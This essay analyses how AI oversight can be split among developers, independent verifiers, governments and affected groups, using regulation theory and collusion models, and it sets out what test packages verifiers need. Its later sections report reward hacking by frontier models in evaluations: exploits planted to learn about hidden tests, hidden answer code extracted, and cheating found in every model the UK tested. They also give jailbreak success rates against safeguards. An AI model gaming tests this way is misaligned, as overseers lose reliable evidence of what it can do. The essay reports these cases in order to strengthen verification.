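# Dividing AI oversight among developers, independent verifiers, governments and affected groups

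## What are the four roles, and what is each for?

AI oversight means finding out what an AI system can do and how it affects people, and making someone act on the findings. The company that built the system knows the most about it, including how the model was trained, what the company's own tests found before release and what users have complained about since. But the company also earns money when people use the model, and usually earns more the sooner the model goes on sale. This gives it a standing reason to make the model look safe, and many of the oversight laws and proposals of 2025 and 2026 are attempts to involve other parties in oversight.

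Publishing more information would help only up to a point. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Readers of a company's public documents often cannot tell under what conditions it ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot, a program that talks to lonely people as a friend would, and it sometimes responds unsafely to users in crisis. The company's safety tests look good, but a few families have saved conversations that show these unsafe responses.

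### The four parties

A developer is a company or body that builds an AI model and decides whether to release it. In oversight, it supplies the model and its own test results, usually under a safety framework, a set of written rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding on safeguards. Only the developer can do this, because no one else has the model's internals, the training process or the records of internal decisions. But the developer's knowledge is limited. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, point out that a machine-learning system learns its rules from data rather than getting them from a programmer, and that people use general-purpose models in ways their designers could not have tested.

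A verifier is an institution separate from the developer that repeats its tests, runs new ones or checks its safety claims. Developers have already used nonprofit research groups such as METR and Apollo Research as verifiers, and in 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to study whether its systems could speed up work on biological weapons. Recent US laws and bills use the term independent verification organisation, or IVO, for a verifier that a government licenses or designates. A verifier is useful mainly because it can examine confidential material and publish a conclusion that people without access can rely on.

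A government sets legal duties and enforces them. It also contributes information and resources. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for a US federal law, lists classified intelligence, expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence, and secure computing among the things no private company can replicate. Someone also has to decide how safe is safe enough. Hadfield and Clark describe how riverboat boilers sometimes exploded until a private institute wrote safety standards for them in 1836. Engineers could settle those standards among themselves because everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode. But people disagree about what fairness requires of an automated hiring system. The International Organization for Standardization, a private body, published statistical measures of AI bias in 2021, but elsewhere in the economy judges, juries and specialist regulators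 work out what fairness requires case by case. Hadfield and Clark want such decisions to stay with people who answer to voters.

An affected group is made up of people affected by a system, such as patients, workers, benefit claimants or parents, or is an organisation that represents them. Its role is to document what the system does to people in ordinary use, much of which outside testers miss. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026), a policy brief by Dias for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, gives the example of a standard test for bias in question answering that covers nine traits, including race, gender, religion and disability, but not caste. To make it work in India, local evaluators had to rewrite the question templates, have people check them for relevance, translate them into seven languages and devise new measures before running an experiment. These evaluators were professional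 testers, not an organised group of people who had suffered caste bias, so the example is better evidence for the value of local knowledge than for giving affected groups a formal role in oversight.

One institution can hold more than one of these roles. The United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2023 to provide publicly accountable evaluations, so part of its government acts as a verifier. Anthropic (2026), in a framework written mainly for the US federal government, suggests that an agency's own testing could one day supplement or replace private evaluators. Dias counts civil society organisations among the bodies that can assess AI independently, and some of these organisations represent affected people. The overlap does no harm in itself, but a government that tests models needs someone to check its tests, just as a private laboratory does.

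### Evaluations and audits

Policy documents often use "evaluation" and "audit" interchangeably, but they mean different things. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. An audit checks a developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard, and it may include evaluations. For the invented chatbot, an evaluation might send several hundred scripted messages from a user in crisis and count the unsafe replies. An audit would check whether the company ran such a test before its last update, who saw the result, and whether the fix it promised reached users.

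Brundage and colleagues think evaluations alone are not enough. They argue that risk comes from software, computing hardware and company decision-making acting together, and that a model can cause harm without being released if staff use it internally. A tester who examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole company makes what they call an abstraction error.

Fathom, a US nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, has the opposite worry. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (2026) warns of verifiers who merely confirm that a company does what its documents promise. Fathom wants verifiers to use their own tools to examine the models themselves.

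Both worries seem right, and it helps to check what work a proposal describes as well as what it calls the role. The job of Anthropic's "independent evaluator", for instance, is closer to an audit. The evaluator would get access to the most capable models, but it would mainly publish a review of the developer's own risk report, covering the rigour of the analysis, the redactions and any disagreement with the conclusions. OpenAI asks for three separate checks: a yearly audit of compliance, a government evaluation before the most capable models go public, and periodic technical assessments by certified outsiders.

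### What each party knows, and what tempts it

| Role | Task | What it alone knows | What it gains by distorting the truth | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the model, tests it first, hands over the model and the results | How it trained the model, what its internal tests found, how its own staff use the model | Earlier release, more sales, lighter legal duties | Verifiers, who repeat its tests; the government, which can punish false statements; its own staff, if the law protects them when they speak up |
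| Verifier | Repeats tests, runs new ones, checks claims | How several developers' models compare under one method; what it saw under a confidentiality agreement | Repeat contracts and continued access | The government, which can withdraw a licence; rival verifiers |
| Government | Sets the required outcomes and enforces them | Classified intelligence, weapons expertise, incident reports closed to the public | Economic growth, a lead over rival countries, freedom from embarrassment | Courts, elected legislators, affected groups with enough information to object |
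| Affected group | Documents what the system does to people | What happened in real use, in a particular language and setting | Attention, members, donations | Rival groups; verifiers, who can try to reproduce its cases; courts |

Developers have a conflict of interest in overseeing themselves, and it persists even when outsiders assess their systems. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

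Verifiers want the companies they check to hire them again. Hadfield and Clark favour private verifiers but accept that a firm competing for AI companies' business may help them cheat on the government's goals. They cite credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis were legally shielded from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. Anthropic describes the same danger from the buyer's side as "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the least demanding evaluator. Verifiers also benefit from laws that require verification. Several of the nearly fifty people who signed *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. This interest doesn't invalidate their argument, but readers should know about it.

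Governments want growth, and sometimes they want to keep problems quiet. Hadfield and Clark concede that no institutional design can make up for a missing will to regulate, and they worry that a country with a decisive lead in AI will be unwilling to slow its own companies. Neglect can do as much damage as favouritism. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the US aviation regulator's oversight was inadequate. Secrecy is harder to deal with because there are often good reasons for it. Anthropic would exempt incident reports from public records laws, in line with existing state law, and such a report might well describe a weakness that attackers could use. But the exemption would also make it hard for outsiders to notice that an agency had received a report and done nothing.

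Affected groups need members, money and press coverage, and a shocking case brings in more of these than a typical one. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), among the best-known advocates of giving such groups power, admit in *Responsive Regulation* that public interest groups "can be captured and corrupted". They expect that the groups given this power will more often than not be private interest groups, and suggest, for example, that the trade association of car rental firms could police car quality. A critic replied in *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* that the two had still not taken the influence of interest groups seriously enough, so their recommendations were unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare.

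### Where the division comes from

The idea of dividing oversight among several parties has two main sources in regulation theory. One is tripartism, which gives public interest groups the regulator's information, a place in negotiations and the power to act if the regulator does not. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed it in *Tripartism* (1991) and called their case for it "purely theoretical".

The other is the regulatory market, which Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic first proposed for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed in their later paper. They start from two shortages. Governments lack the technical skill to turn broad aims into detailed requirements at the speed AI moves. Industry has the skill, but if it writes the requirements then nobody whom the public elected has made the choices. Their remedy separates the aim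 from the method, and it works roughly like this:

1. The government sets an outcome. It may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The law obliges AI companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator, though each company can choose which one, and can switch.
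4. The government audits the private regulators against the outcome and suspends or revokes the licences of those that fall short.

Private regulators in this scheme compete on cost and efficiency. The licence fixes how well they must protect the public, so they are not supposed to compete on that. The scheme therefore depends on the government being able to measure how well the public is protected, which is much easier in some areas than others. Accidents can be counted, but the paper's example for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, is the risk that someone uses one to make a biological weapon, and ideally there will be no cases of that to count. Hadfield and Clark propose that an expert group judge whether a testing company's methods warrant "high confidence" that a model would resist such use, with more specific measures to follow over time. That may be the best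 anyone can do, but it relies on expert opinion instead of the measured result the scheme was supposed to have.

Hadfield and Clark say that a market of private regulators will be hard to sustain where only two or three companies build a given kind of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must face a real risk of losing them. One advantage they see is that a government might supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, but this advantage mostly disappears at the frontier, where there are few developers. Fathom, which supports competition among verifiers, grants that competition fits voluntary schemes more naturally than compulsory ones.

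The idea has nonetheless spread. It was one of the main inspirations for *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proposes that private bodies develop the standards, evaluations and audits for frontier AI. By the middle of 2026, Fathom was describing it as the separation of builder, tester and standard-setter. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced that July, would have independent verification organisations review the largest developers.

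The proposals separate the three to different degrees. Fathom ranks OpenAI's version as the weakest because developers would hire their own auditor. That criticism is fair to the yearly audit but less fair to the blueprint as a whole, which would also have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, certify the organisations that carry out the periodic technical assessments.

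### The missing fourth role

Tripartism has a firm, a regulator and a public interest group, but no independent tester. The regulatory market has a firm, a government and a private regulator, but no public interest group. Together they give the four roles. The 2026 proposals mostly derive from the regulatory market and, like it, tend to have only three roles.

One reason for this is that in Hadfield and Clark's scheme the government already acts for the public when it sets the outcomes. They also doubt that bringing more groups into industry's standards committees would solve much, because they object to private bodies making political choices at all. A second reason is the subject matter. Anthropic's framework covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems and automated research that could make the other three worse. No patients' association has experience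 of an AI-assisted epidemic, so it is hard to say what an affected group would contribute on such risks that a good laboratory would not.

The argument weakens as the harm becomes more ordinary. A chatbot that mishandles a crisis falls outside all four of Anthropic's categories. OpenAI would have companies report "dangerous model behavior", which might cover such a case, but it leaves youth protection to the states. Fathom prefers voluntary verification for harms to person and property. Brundage and colleagues would include addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm in the scope of an audit. Users and their families are likely to have the earliest evidence of harms like these.

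The proposals offer such people little. Anthropic proposes a yearly review of which developers the rules cover, with input from civil society, industry, academia and other parts of government. Brundage and colleagues would let outsiders read a summarised or redacted audit report. Hadfield and Clark imagine a private regulator of camera drones that might set up a complaints channel, and another that might use jury-like panels of ordinary people to judge whether facial recognition treats different groups fairly. All of these would be better than having no channel, but none would entitle the people affected to see what the regulator sees, or oblige anyone to test the behaviour they had complained about.

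## Why set the roles against one another?

The argument for setting several parties against one another assumes that nobody can reliably pick out honest overseers in advance. Its best-known version is James Madison's *Federalist 51*, published in February 1788 in support of the proposed US Constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," Madison wrote, and if angels governed, nobody would need controls on the government either.

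Madison wanted each branch of government to have the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. The means are legal powers. The motives come from tying officials' own interests to the rights of their office, so that senators who defend the Senate also defend their own power. Madison added that members of each branch should depend as little as possible on the others for their pay, because otherwise their independence would be "merely nominal".

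By this standard, every party that might check a developer lacks something. Affected groups have the motive but would have little power under most of the 2026 proposals. Verifiers fail Madison's test on pay if the developer pays them. Governments have the power but also want economic growth. The question for the theory is whether these parties can make up for one another's different defects.

### How a verifier and a developer collude

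Economists have since made Madison's worry more precise. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) analyses an arrangement of three parties: a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it and knows things the principal doesn't, and a supervisor who tries to find those things out for the principal. In AI oversight these are roughly the government, the developer and the verifier. Sometimes the supervisor finds hard evidence about the agent and sometimes it finds nothing. It can't forge evidence, but it can falsely report that it found nothing, and the principal can't tell the difference. If the evidence would cost the agent money, the agent can share some of that money with the supervisor in return for silence. The payment could take the form of next year's contract rather than a bribe.

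Suppose a verifier finds a serious fault, and hiding it is worth $10m to the developer. The verifier would lose $40m in fines and lost business if the truth came out, but the chance of that is only 10%, so its expected loss is $4m. Any favour worth between $4m and $10m would leave both sides better off, so the penalty doesn't deter the deal, even though it is four times the developer's gain.

The government could respond by raising the penalty above $100m, but few verifiers could pay that. It could instead offer the verifier a reward of more than $6m for reporting the fault, so that silence would cost the verifier over $10m in all. It could also make exposure more likely. If an affected group has its own 20% chance of exposing the fault, the chance that the fault stays hidden falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The chance of exposure then rises to 28% and the verifier's expected loss to $11.2m, which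 is more than the developer can offer, and the government pays no reward.

The margin is thin and depends on several assumptions. If hiding the fault were worth $12m, the deal would be worth making again. If the group would hear of every fault that was going to come out anyway, the two chances overlap, so exposure is only 20% likely and the expected loss is $8m. The verifier must also be able to pay. A nonprofit with $5m in assets can't lose $40m, so even at a 28% chance of exposure its expected loss is only $1.4m. On the other hand, the example leaves out the developer's own losses from exposure. If those came to more than $60m, the deal would not be worth making even at a 10% chance of discovery.

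The agent can also collude with the supervisor by paying it not to investigate. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and shows that the principal can safely ignore it when supervision is likely to turn up information at low cost. That condition may not hold for frontier models, which are expensive to test thoroughly. A verifier that agrees to run only a narrow set of tests has no hidden findings for a whistleblower to leak, so penalties for hiding findings don't deter it. Affected groups are especially useful here because their evidence comes from people using the product, whether or not the verifier looked.

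### Splitting the overseer

A government can also divide the supervisor's job. Laffont and Martimort, in *Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior* (1999), assumed that regulators are self-interested and will collude with the company they oversee if they benefit. They found that dividing tasks and monitoring tools among several regulators can limit their ability to make harmful deals and leave society better off. This result depends on each regulator offering a corrupt deal that the company would accept whatever its private circumstances, so it doesn't prove that two overseers are always better than one.

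The overseers can also have different aims. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, asked why governments give their ministries clashing missions instead of telling all of them to pursue the public good. One answer involves a state-owned company whose investment project has run over budget. Suppose finishing it will cost another $100m and bring benefits of $120m, of which $70m is revenue and the rest goes to consumers. A government that counts all the benefits will finish the project, regardless of what has already been spent. The company's managers can foresee this, so they have little reason to keep costs down. But if an overrun hands the decision to a finance ministry that counts only revenue, the ministry will stop the project because $70m is less than $100m. Stopping is wasteful once the overrun has happened, but the threat of it makes an overrun less likely.

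Something similar could happen with AI products. Once a chatbot has a million users, a regulator that weighs every cost and benefit may reasonably leave it on sale while the company works on fixing a flaw. A company that expects this has less reason to test carefully before release. If a body whose only duty was safety took over the decision after a serious incident, the company would have more to lose from skipping the tests.

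Dividing oversight is meant to reduce what a company earns from knowing its own business better than its regulators do, but it can also make production less efficient. Martimort (1999) found both effects in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, which compared one regulator with two that act in sequence.

### Why two partisans can find more than one neutral investigator

The argument so far concerns evidence that someone already has. But someone must first find that evidence, and a neutral investigator can have surprisingly little incentive to look for it. Tirole set out a simple version of this incentive argument in the 1993 paper, and Dewatripont and Tirole gave the full theory in *Advocates* (1999).

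A regulator could restrict the invented companion chatbot, clear it for wider use, or leave things as they are. It restricts the chatbot if it sees only evidence of harm, and clears it if it sees only evidence of benefit. If it sees neither, or both, it changes nothing. One investigator can search for either kind of evidence or for both. Each search costs the same and succeeds 60% of the time. The key assumption is that the investigator's reward depends on the regulator's decision and not on the evidence itself, which may be hard to describe in a contract. Tirole's examples include lawyers, whose pay can depend on winning the case.

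Suppose the investigator earns a bonus whenever the regulator acts. Searching in one direction gives a 60% chance of the bonus. Searching in both directions earns it only if exactly one search succeeds, because opposing pieces of evidence cancel out. The chance of that is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, so the investigator would do twice the work for a smaller chance of a reward. Tirole showed that if a search succeeds more than half the time, no reward based on the decision alone will make one investigator search both ways.

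When evidence is rarer, one investigator can be paid to search in both directions, but this is expensive. If each search succeeds 40% of the time and pay can't fall below zero, the bonus has to be 12.5 times the cost of a search. The investigator's expected pay is then six times the cost of a search, for doing two searches.

With two investigators, the conflict disappears. One looks only for harm and the other only for benefit, and each earns a bonus only if the regulator adopts that side's policy. If each search succeeds 60% of the time, each side wins 24% of the time, so a bonus of a little over four times the cost of a search is enough to make searching worthwhile. On average, the regulator pays no more than the searches cost.

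How much this supports an adversarial design for AI oversight depends largely on whether someone can judge evidence directly. Tirole notes that one investigator would do as well as two if a government could pay a fixed amount for each sound finding. Verifiers usually earn a fee whatever they find, but their next contract may depend on whether the developer liked the outcome. *Partisan Advocates*, a later theoretical paper, extends the analysis to contracts that pay for information as well as decisions, and finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial experts.

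Advocates also hide evidence. A company searching for evidence of benefit may find evidence of harm, which it has no reason to hand over. Tirole expects this to create a bias towards inaction, because the regulator may change nothing when one side is hiding bad news and the other has found nothing. A single investigator who can discard evidence creates a different bias. They have good reason to look for both benefit and harm, because doing so raises their chance of having something to show from 60% to 84%. But if they find evidence of both, they may suppress one to get a decision.

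The example assumes that both sides search equally well, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose good evidence exists on both sides, but the chatbot company finds its evidence 60% of the time while the families find theirs only 10% of the time. The regulator will side with the company in 54% of cases and with the families in 4%. A right to be heard would barely change those figures, but giving the families access to records or money to hire a tester might.

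### What a public interest group changes

Ayres and Braithwaite's case for tripartism starts from the problem that familiarity between regulators and companies encourages both cooperation and corruption. *Responsive Regulation* cites Grabosky and Braithwaite's study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, which found that agencies were more likely to cooperate with companies instead of prosecuting them if they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same companies, and recruited many inspectors from that industry. These conditions let trust develop, but they are also ideal for corruption because both sides can slowly find out whether the other will keep a dishonest bargain. Frontier AI already meets most of these conditions, with few developers, few qualified verifiers and a shared pool of staff.

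In an example the book borrows from the political scientist John Scholz, a regulator can enforce flexibly, forgiving small breaches, or insist on every rule. A company can try to meet the law's aims or evade them. The figures are the amount of sulphur removed from the air each year and the company's annual cost.

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Company pursues the law's aims | 100 tons, $2m | 125 tons, $4m |
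| Company evades | 50 tons, $1m | 75 tons, $3m |

A regulator and a company both do better if they cooperate than if they are hostile to each other, but each can gain in the short run by betraying the other. If they expect to deal with each other repeatedly, cooperation can last, provided that the regulator retaliates when the company cheats.

In this model, a captured regulator counts the company's welfare as part of its own. Each $1m the company saves corresponds to 25 tons in the table, so we can put both on one scale and apply the book's formula. A regulator that gives the company's interests a third of the weight is indifferent between punishing a cheat and letting it go. If it gives them any more weight, it never punishes, and the company can evade safely.

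Ayres and Braithwaite argue that some capture is useful. A regulator with no concern for the company might let it cut pollution by a cheap new method and then demand the expensive equipment as well. On the figures in the table, this temptation also disappears at a weight of one third, so the same weight makes a regulator both reasonable and harmless. They propose a professional culture in which regulators look down on both pointless strictness and tolerance of cheating. That seems sensible, but such a culture is much harder to write into law than a right to sue.

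Giving a public interest group the power to enforce the law makes capture more expensive. The company now has to capture both the regulator and the group, because either can punish it. With several groups, it can evade the rules only as far as the least captured one allows. If evading the rules is worth $5m and capturing each overseer costs $2m, capturing a lone regulator is profitable, but capturing a regulator and two groups, for $6m, is not. Ayres and Braithwaite add that some activists can't be bought at any price, and ask what company would be foolish enough to try to bribe Ralph Nader, the US consumer campaigner.

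They also explain why the group needs the regulator's information and a seat in negotiations as well as a right to sue. A group that can't see how the company behaves will always prefer strict enforcement, because strictness removes more sulphur in both rows of the table. It can't reward good behaviour it can't observe, and it will sometimes attack companies that are complying, so companies have less reason to comply. A developer that fears unfair criticism from campaigners therefore has some reason to show them more of how it behaves.

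Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that a group asking for more than the law requires can bring a bargain closer to the legal standard. If the company pushes for less than the law requires and an honest regulator asks for exactly what it requires, they will settle below the standard. The group's demands pull the result back up. An equally powerful group could leave the result further from the standard than it would be without the group only if it started more than twice as far above the standard as the company started below it. If the three split the difference, it would have to start more than two and a half times as far above. Ayres and Braithwaite consider that implausible, partly because few groups can match an industry's power.

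### When the group is captured too

In the earlier example of collusion, the affected group raised the verifier's expected loss from $4m to $11.2m. But if the developer can buy the group's silence, the loss falls back to $4m, which leaves the developer up to $6m to pay the group. A single group therefore deters the deal only if it would refuse $6m, and many small charities depend on donations far smaller than that.

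Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is "contestable guardianship". The regulator's information goes to all the members of many groups, so members can vote out leaders who have sold out, or leave and start a rival group. The idea is based on an economic theory in which a monopolist keeps prices down for fear that a competitor will enter. One of them had seen something like it while running the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations. According to *Tripartism*, the federation could staff only about 50 of the national standards body's committees at a time, and it asked for drafts and minutes from some of the others. The standards body still warned it about committees that mattered to consumers, because it expected trouble if the federation found out later.

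According to the same article's notes, few real markets behave as the theory of contestable markets predicts, and several studies of US airline routes, a favourite example, rejected it. The notes also quote Ross Cheit's view that who actually takes part matters, not who could. These doubts seem stronger for AI's technical risks than for its everyday harms. Parents who distrust a children's safety charity can start another one and collect cases. A new group hoping to challenge a verifier's findings on cyber weapons would need expertise and access to models that very few people have.

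A group's own leaders can capture it, as well as companies. They may serve a political party or use the group to enter politics. They may also prefer conflict to results, because conflict can bring in donations and members. Ayres and Braithwaite expect real power to reduce this, because a group that can win lasting changes has less need of symbolic victories. But they discuss contrary evidence from Scholz, who found that workplace safety enforcement in 34 US states was less effective where labour was more involved. They reply that poor enforcement may have caused workers to complain more, and that filing complaints is a very weak form of participation. Both replies are reasonable, but they leave the effect of stronger participation unknown.

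### Game models of AI oversight

A few researchers have used evolutionary game theory to model AI oversight directly. In these models, large populations of players try out strategies and tend to copy those that do better, so players don't have to work out the best strategy in advance.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han's *Both Eyes Open* (2023) applies the method to regulatory markets and compares two ways for a government to pay the private regulators. A "bounty" scheme, like the $6m reward in the collusion example, pays them only when they catch unsafe behaviour. But companies learn to behave more safely when detection is good, so regulators earn fewer bounties and have less reason to invest in better tests. *Both Eyes Open* recommends "vigilant" incentives, under which the government pays the regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. This rewards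 a regulator for keeping companies safe as well as for catching them out. It also requires the government to learn about misses from someone other than the regulator, and affected groups are an obvious source.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi et al., 2024) models users, developers and regulators. In its model, developers build trustworthy systems only if regulators have a reason to do their job well. If governments reward good regulators, some trustworthy development and some user trust emerge, as long as the systems are not too risky for users. If users instead base their trust on how effective the regulators are, good regulation emerges as long as it doesn't cost too much. This second approach assumes that users can tell good regulators from bad ones, which is close to the problem that oversight is meant to solve.

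In *Media and Responsible AI Governance* (2025), Balabanova and colleagues add commentators who can investigate developers or regulators and advise users. They find that good reporting can partly substitute for weak official regulation, but only if the commentators' costs and rewards make it worthwhile. They also run simulations with large language models as the players.

All three papers' results depend on modelling choices, not data about real regulators. Learning by imitation also fits some AI risks much better than others. Companies that run customer-service chatbots can watch one another's mistakes and fines for years. But only a few companies build frontier models, and for the worst risks a single failure might come before anyone had learned to avoid it.

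### When the checks fail together

Opposed interests do little good if all the parties rely on the same information. Suppose three parties check a system and each misses 30% of its faults. If their misses are independent, 2.7% of faults (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get past all three. If a common cause makes all three miss the same 20% of faults, about 20% get past all three, even though each party's miss rate is still 30%.

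In the chatbot case, the common cause might be that the company, the verifier and the government all test with short scripted conversations, while the unsafe replies mostly appear after weeks of use. A fourth test of the same kind would leave the share of faults that escape at 20%. But if the families' saved conversations caught half of all faults, including half of those the scripts miss, that share would fall to about 10%. A fairly poor check that uses a different source can therefore catch more of the remaining faults than a good one that repeats the others.

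Adding checkers can also make each one less careful. If one careful verifier catches 70% of faults, two working independently catch 91%, and a third adds only 6.3 percentage points. Knowing this, each of the three may decide that careful work isn't worth the expense. If they all cut back until each misses 70% of faults, about 34% escape everyone, compared with 30% for one careful verifier working alone. Publishing each party's findings separately would help, because it would show who had missed what.

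Deadlock benefits whoever prefers the status quo. If a developer needs permission before release, a stalemate keeps the model off the market, and a rival or a hostile group could exploit that. Once the model is on sale, a stalemate keeps it there, and the developer gains from the delay. Ayres and Braithwaite preferred to include a single public interest group in negotiations, partly to avoid delay where making no decision is the worst outcome. But a company can capture one group more easily than several, unless other groups can credibly threaten to replace it.

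The checks can also fail if all the parties strike a bargain. A developer might settle with the families on confidential terms, keep the verifier on contract, and persuade a government that wants investment not to ask further questions. Each party could defend its own part, but users would still know nothing about the fault. Tirole describes a version of this problem inside government, where two ministries with opposed missions do no better than one if they settle their differences without requiring any concession from the company. The second ministry is then useful only if the two have separate sources of information or something else makes a deal difficult. If a prime minister takes over the decisions of both ministries, there is again only one overseer, even if the ministries remain formally separate.

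## What must developers hand over so that others can repeat their tests?

A published test result depends on many choices about which model to run, what to ask it and how to mark its answers. Someone who sees only the result can't check it.

Suppose the developer of a companion chatbot reports that 2% of its replies to users in crisis were unsafe. To repeat that test, a verifier needs the exact model version, system prompt, tools and state of the safeguards. The verifier also needs the number of attempts, the scoring rules, the raw transcripts and the results of any tests that went badly.

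### What the package contains

The version matters because a company may keep changing a model after sending it out for testing. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, METR received an early version that "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the model's system card (the document a developer publishes with a new model), quotes the phrase. The mismatch does little harm when testing how much the model can speed up AI research, since METR tested the stronger version. But a mismatch could matter a lot for the chatbot, because changes made just before release might affect how it answers people in crisis. A verifier therefore needs to identify both versions and know what changed between them. A dated version history would also let the verifier replay the families' saved conversations on the model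 that produced them.

Testing a model both with and without its safeguards measures what a user can get from the product and what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, OpenAI supplied the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual guardrails. It also gave METR the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

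The system prompt is the text that a company puts in front of every conversation. An instruction to stay cheerful, for instance, could change how the chatbot answers someone in despair. METR believes that the prompts in test software can affect how often models cheat. The rest of the software around the model, which testers call the harness, also matters because it determines which tools the model can use and how much it remembers between steps.

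The number of attempts matters most when the tester is trying to break something. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It gives a 1.4% success rate for a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards. Someone who tried 100 times would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once if attempts were independent, but they are not, because some people are much better at this than others. In one of Gray Swan's public contests, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and 2.8% of them worked, but only 1,179 people ever succeeded, averaging 133 successes each. Readers of a test report therefore need to know who tried and how often, as well as the success rate.

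A test's result can depend on its scoring rules. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found that the final measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated the runs with cheating. For the chatbot, the equivalent question is whether a kind reply that ignores an obvious cry for help counts as unsafe.

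A raw transcript records everything the model wrote and did during a trial. Without transcripts, a verifier would struggle to notice cheating, since a successful cheat looks like a good score. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a language model read each full transcript and flag any action that broke the rules. They checked this monitor against cases of cheating that people had found by hand, but they still treat their counts as lower bounds. All five frontier models they tested had cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

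Finally, the verifier needs the tests that went badly. Suppose the chatbot's true rate of unsafe replies is 3%, and the developer runs a 200-trial test five times and publishes the lowest result. The published rate will average about 1.7%, even though every number in the report is accurate. A verifier that gets only the published run cannot know that the other four exist. Unfavourable results are therefore the hardest item to secure, because a company can hand over everything else and still leave them out.

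### Rerunning, rebuilding and replacing a test

A verifier with the whole package has several ways to use it, and they answer different questions.

| What the verifier does | What this can reveal | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the developer's test with the same model, prompts and code | Mistakes, lucky results, invented results | Any flaw in the test itself |
| Rebuilds the test from a description, with its own prompts and scoring | Whether the result depends on the developer's wording or marking | Harms the developer didn't ask about |
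| Designs a new test | Problems the developer never looked for | Whether the developer's own figure was right |

Rerunning the test first usually makes sense, because it takes little work and makes the other results easier to interpret. If a rerun of the chatbot test gives 2% and a rebuilt test gives 5%, the cause probably lies in the prompts or the scoring. If the rerun gives 5%, the verifier should suspect the version, the settings or the original report. A verifier that starts with a rebuilt test and gets 5% can't tell which of these is the cause.

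Outside testers of frontier models often design new tests instead of repeating the developer's. In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 over 10 business days through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. It used five tasks, including a budget version of a public AI research competition and a set of rated conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. This was a reasonable use of ten days, but it left Anthropic's own measurements largely unchecked.

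Reruns suit developers better than new tests do, because the developer chose the original test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of only validating the approach a company has already picked. A verifier who can run only one test will probably find more with a new one than with a rerun, but then nobody will have checked the number the developer advertises.

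### How much the setup can change a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, the figure listed on the *Results* page of ARC Prize, which runs the test. The same model scored 70.3% on ARC Prize's standard harness, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The higher score cost $4,100 to produce, and the lower one cost $24,200.

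ARC Prize had seen the same thing with the previous model and explained it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The amount of reasoning testers allowed also mattered, but mainly on the standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the adapter, no setting scored below 96.7%.

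The choice of harness can also change the ranking. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's results page lists Astra ahead, with 100% to Fable 5.2's 97.7%.

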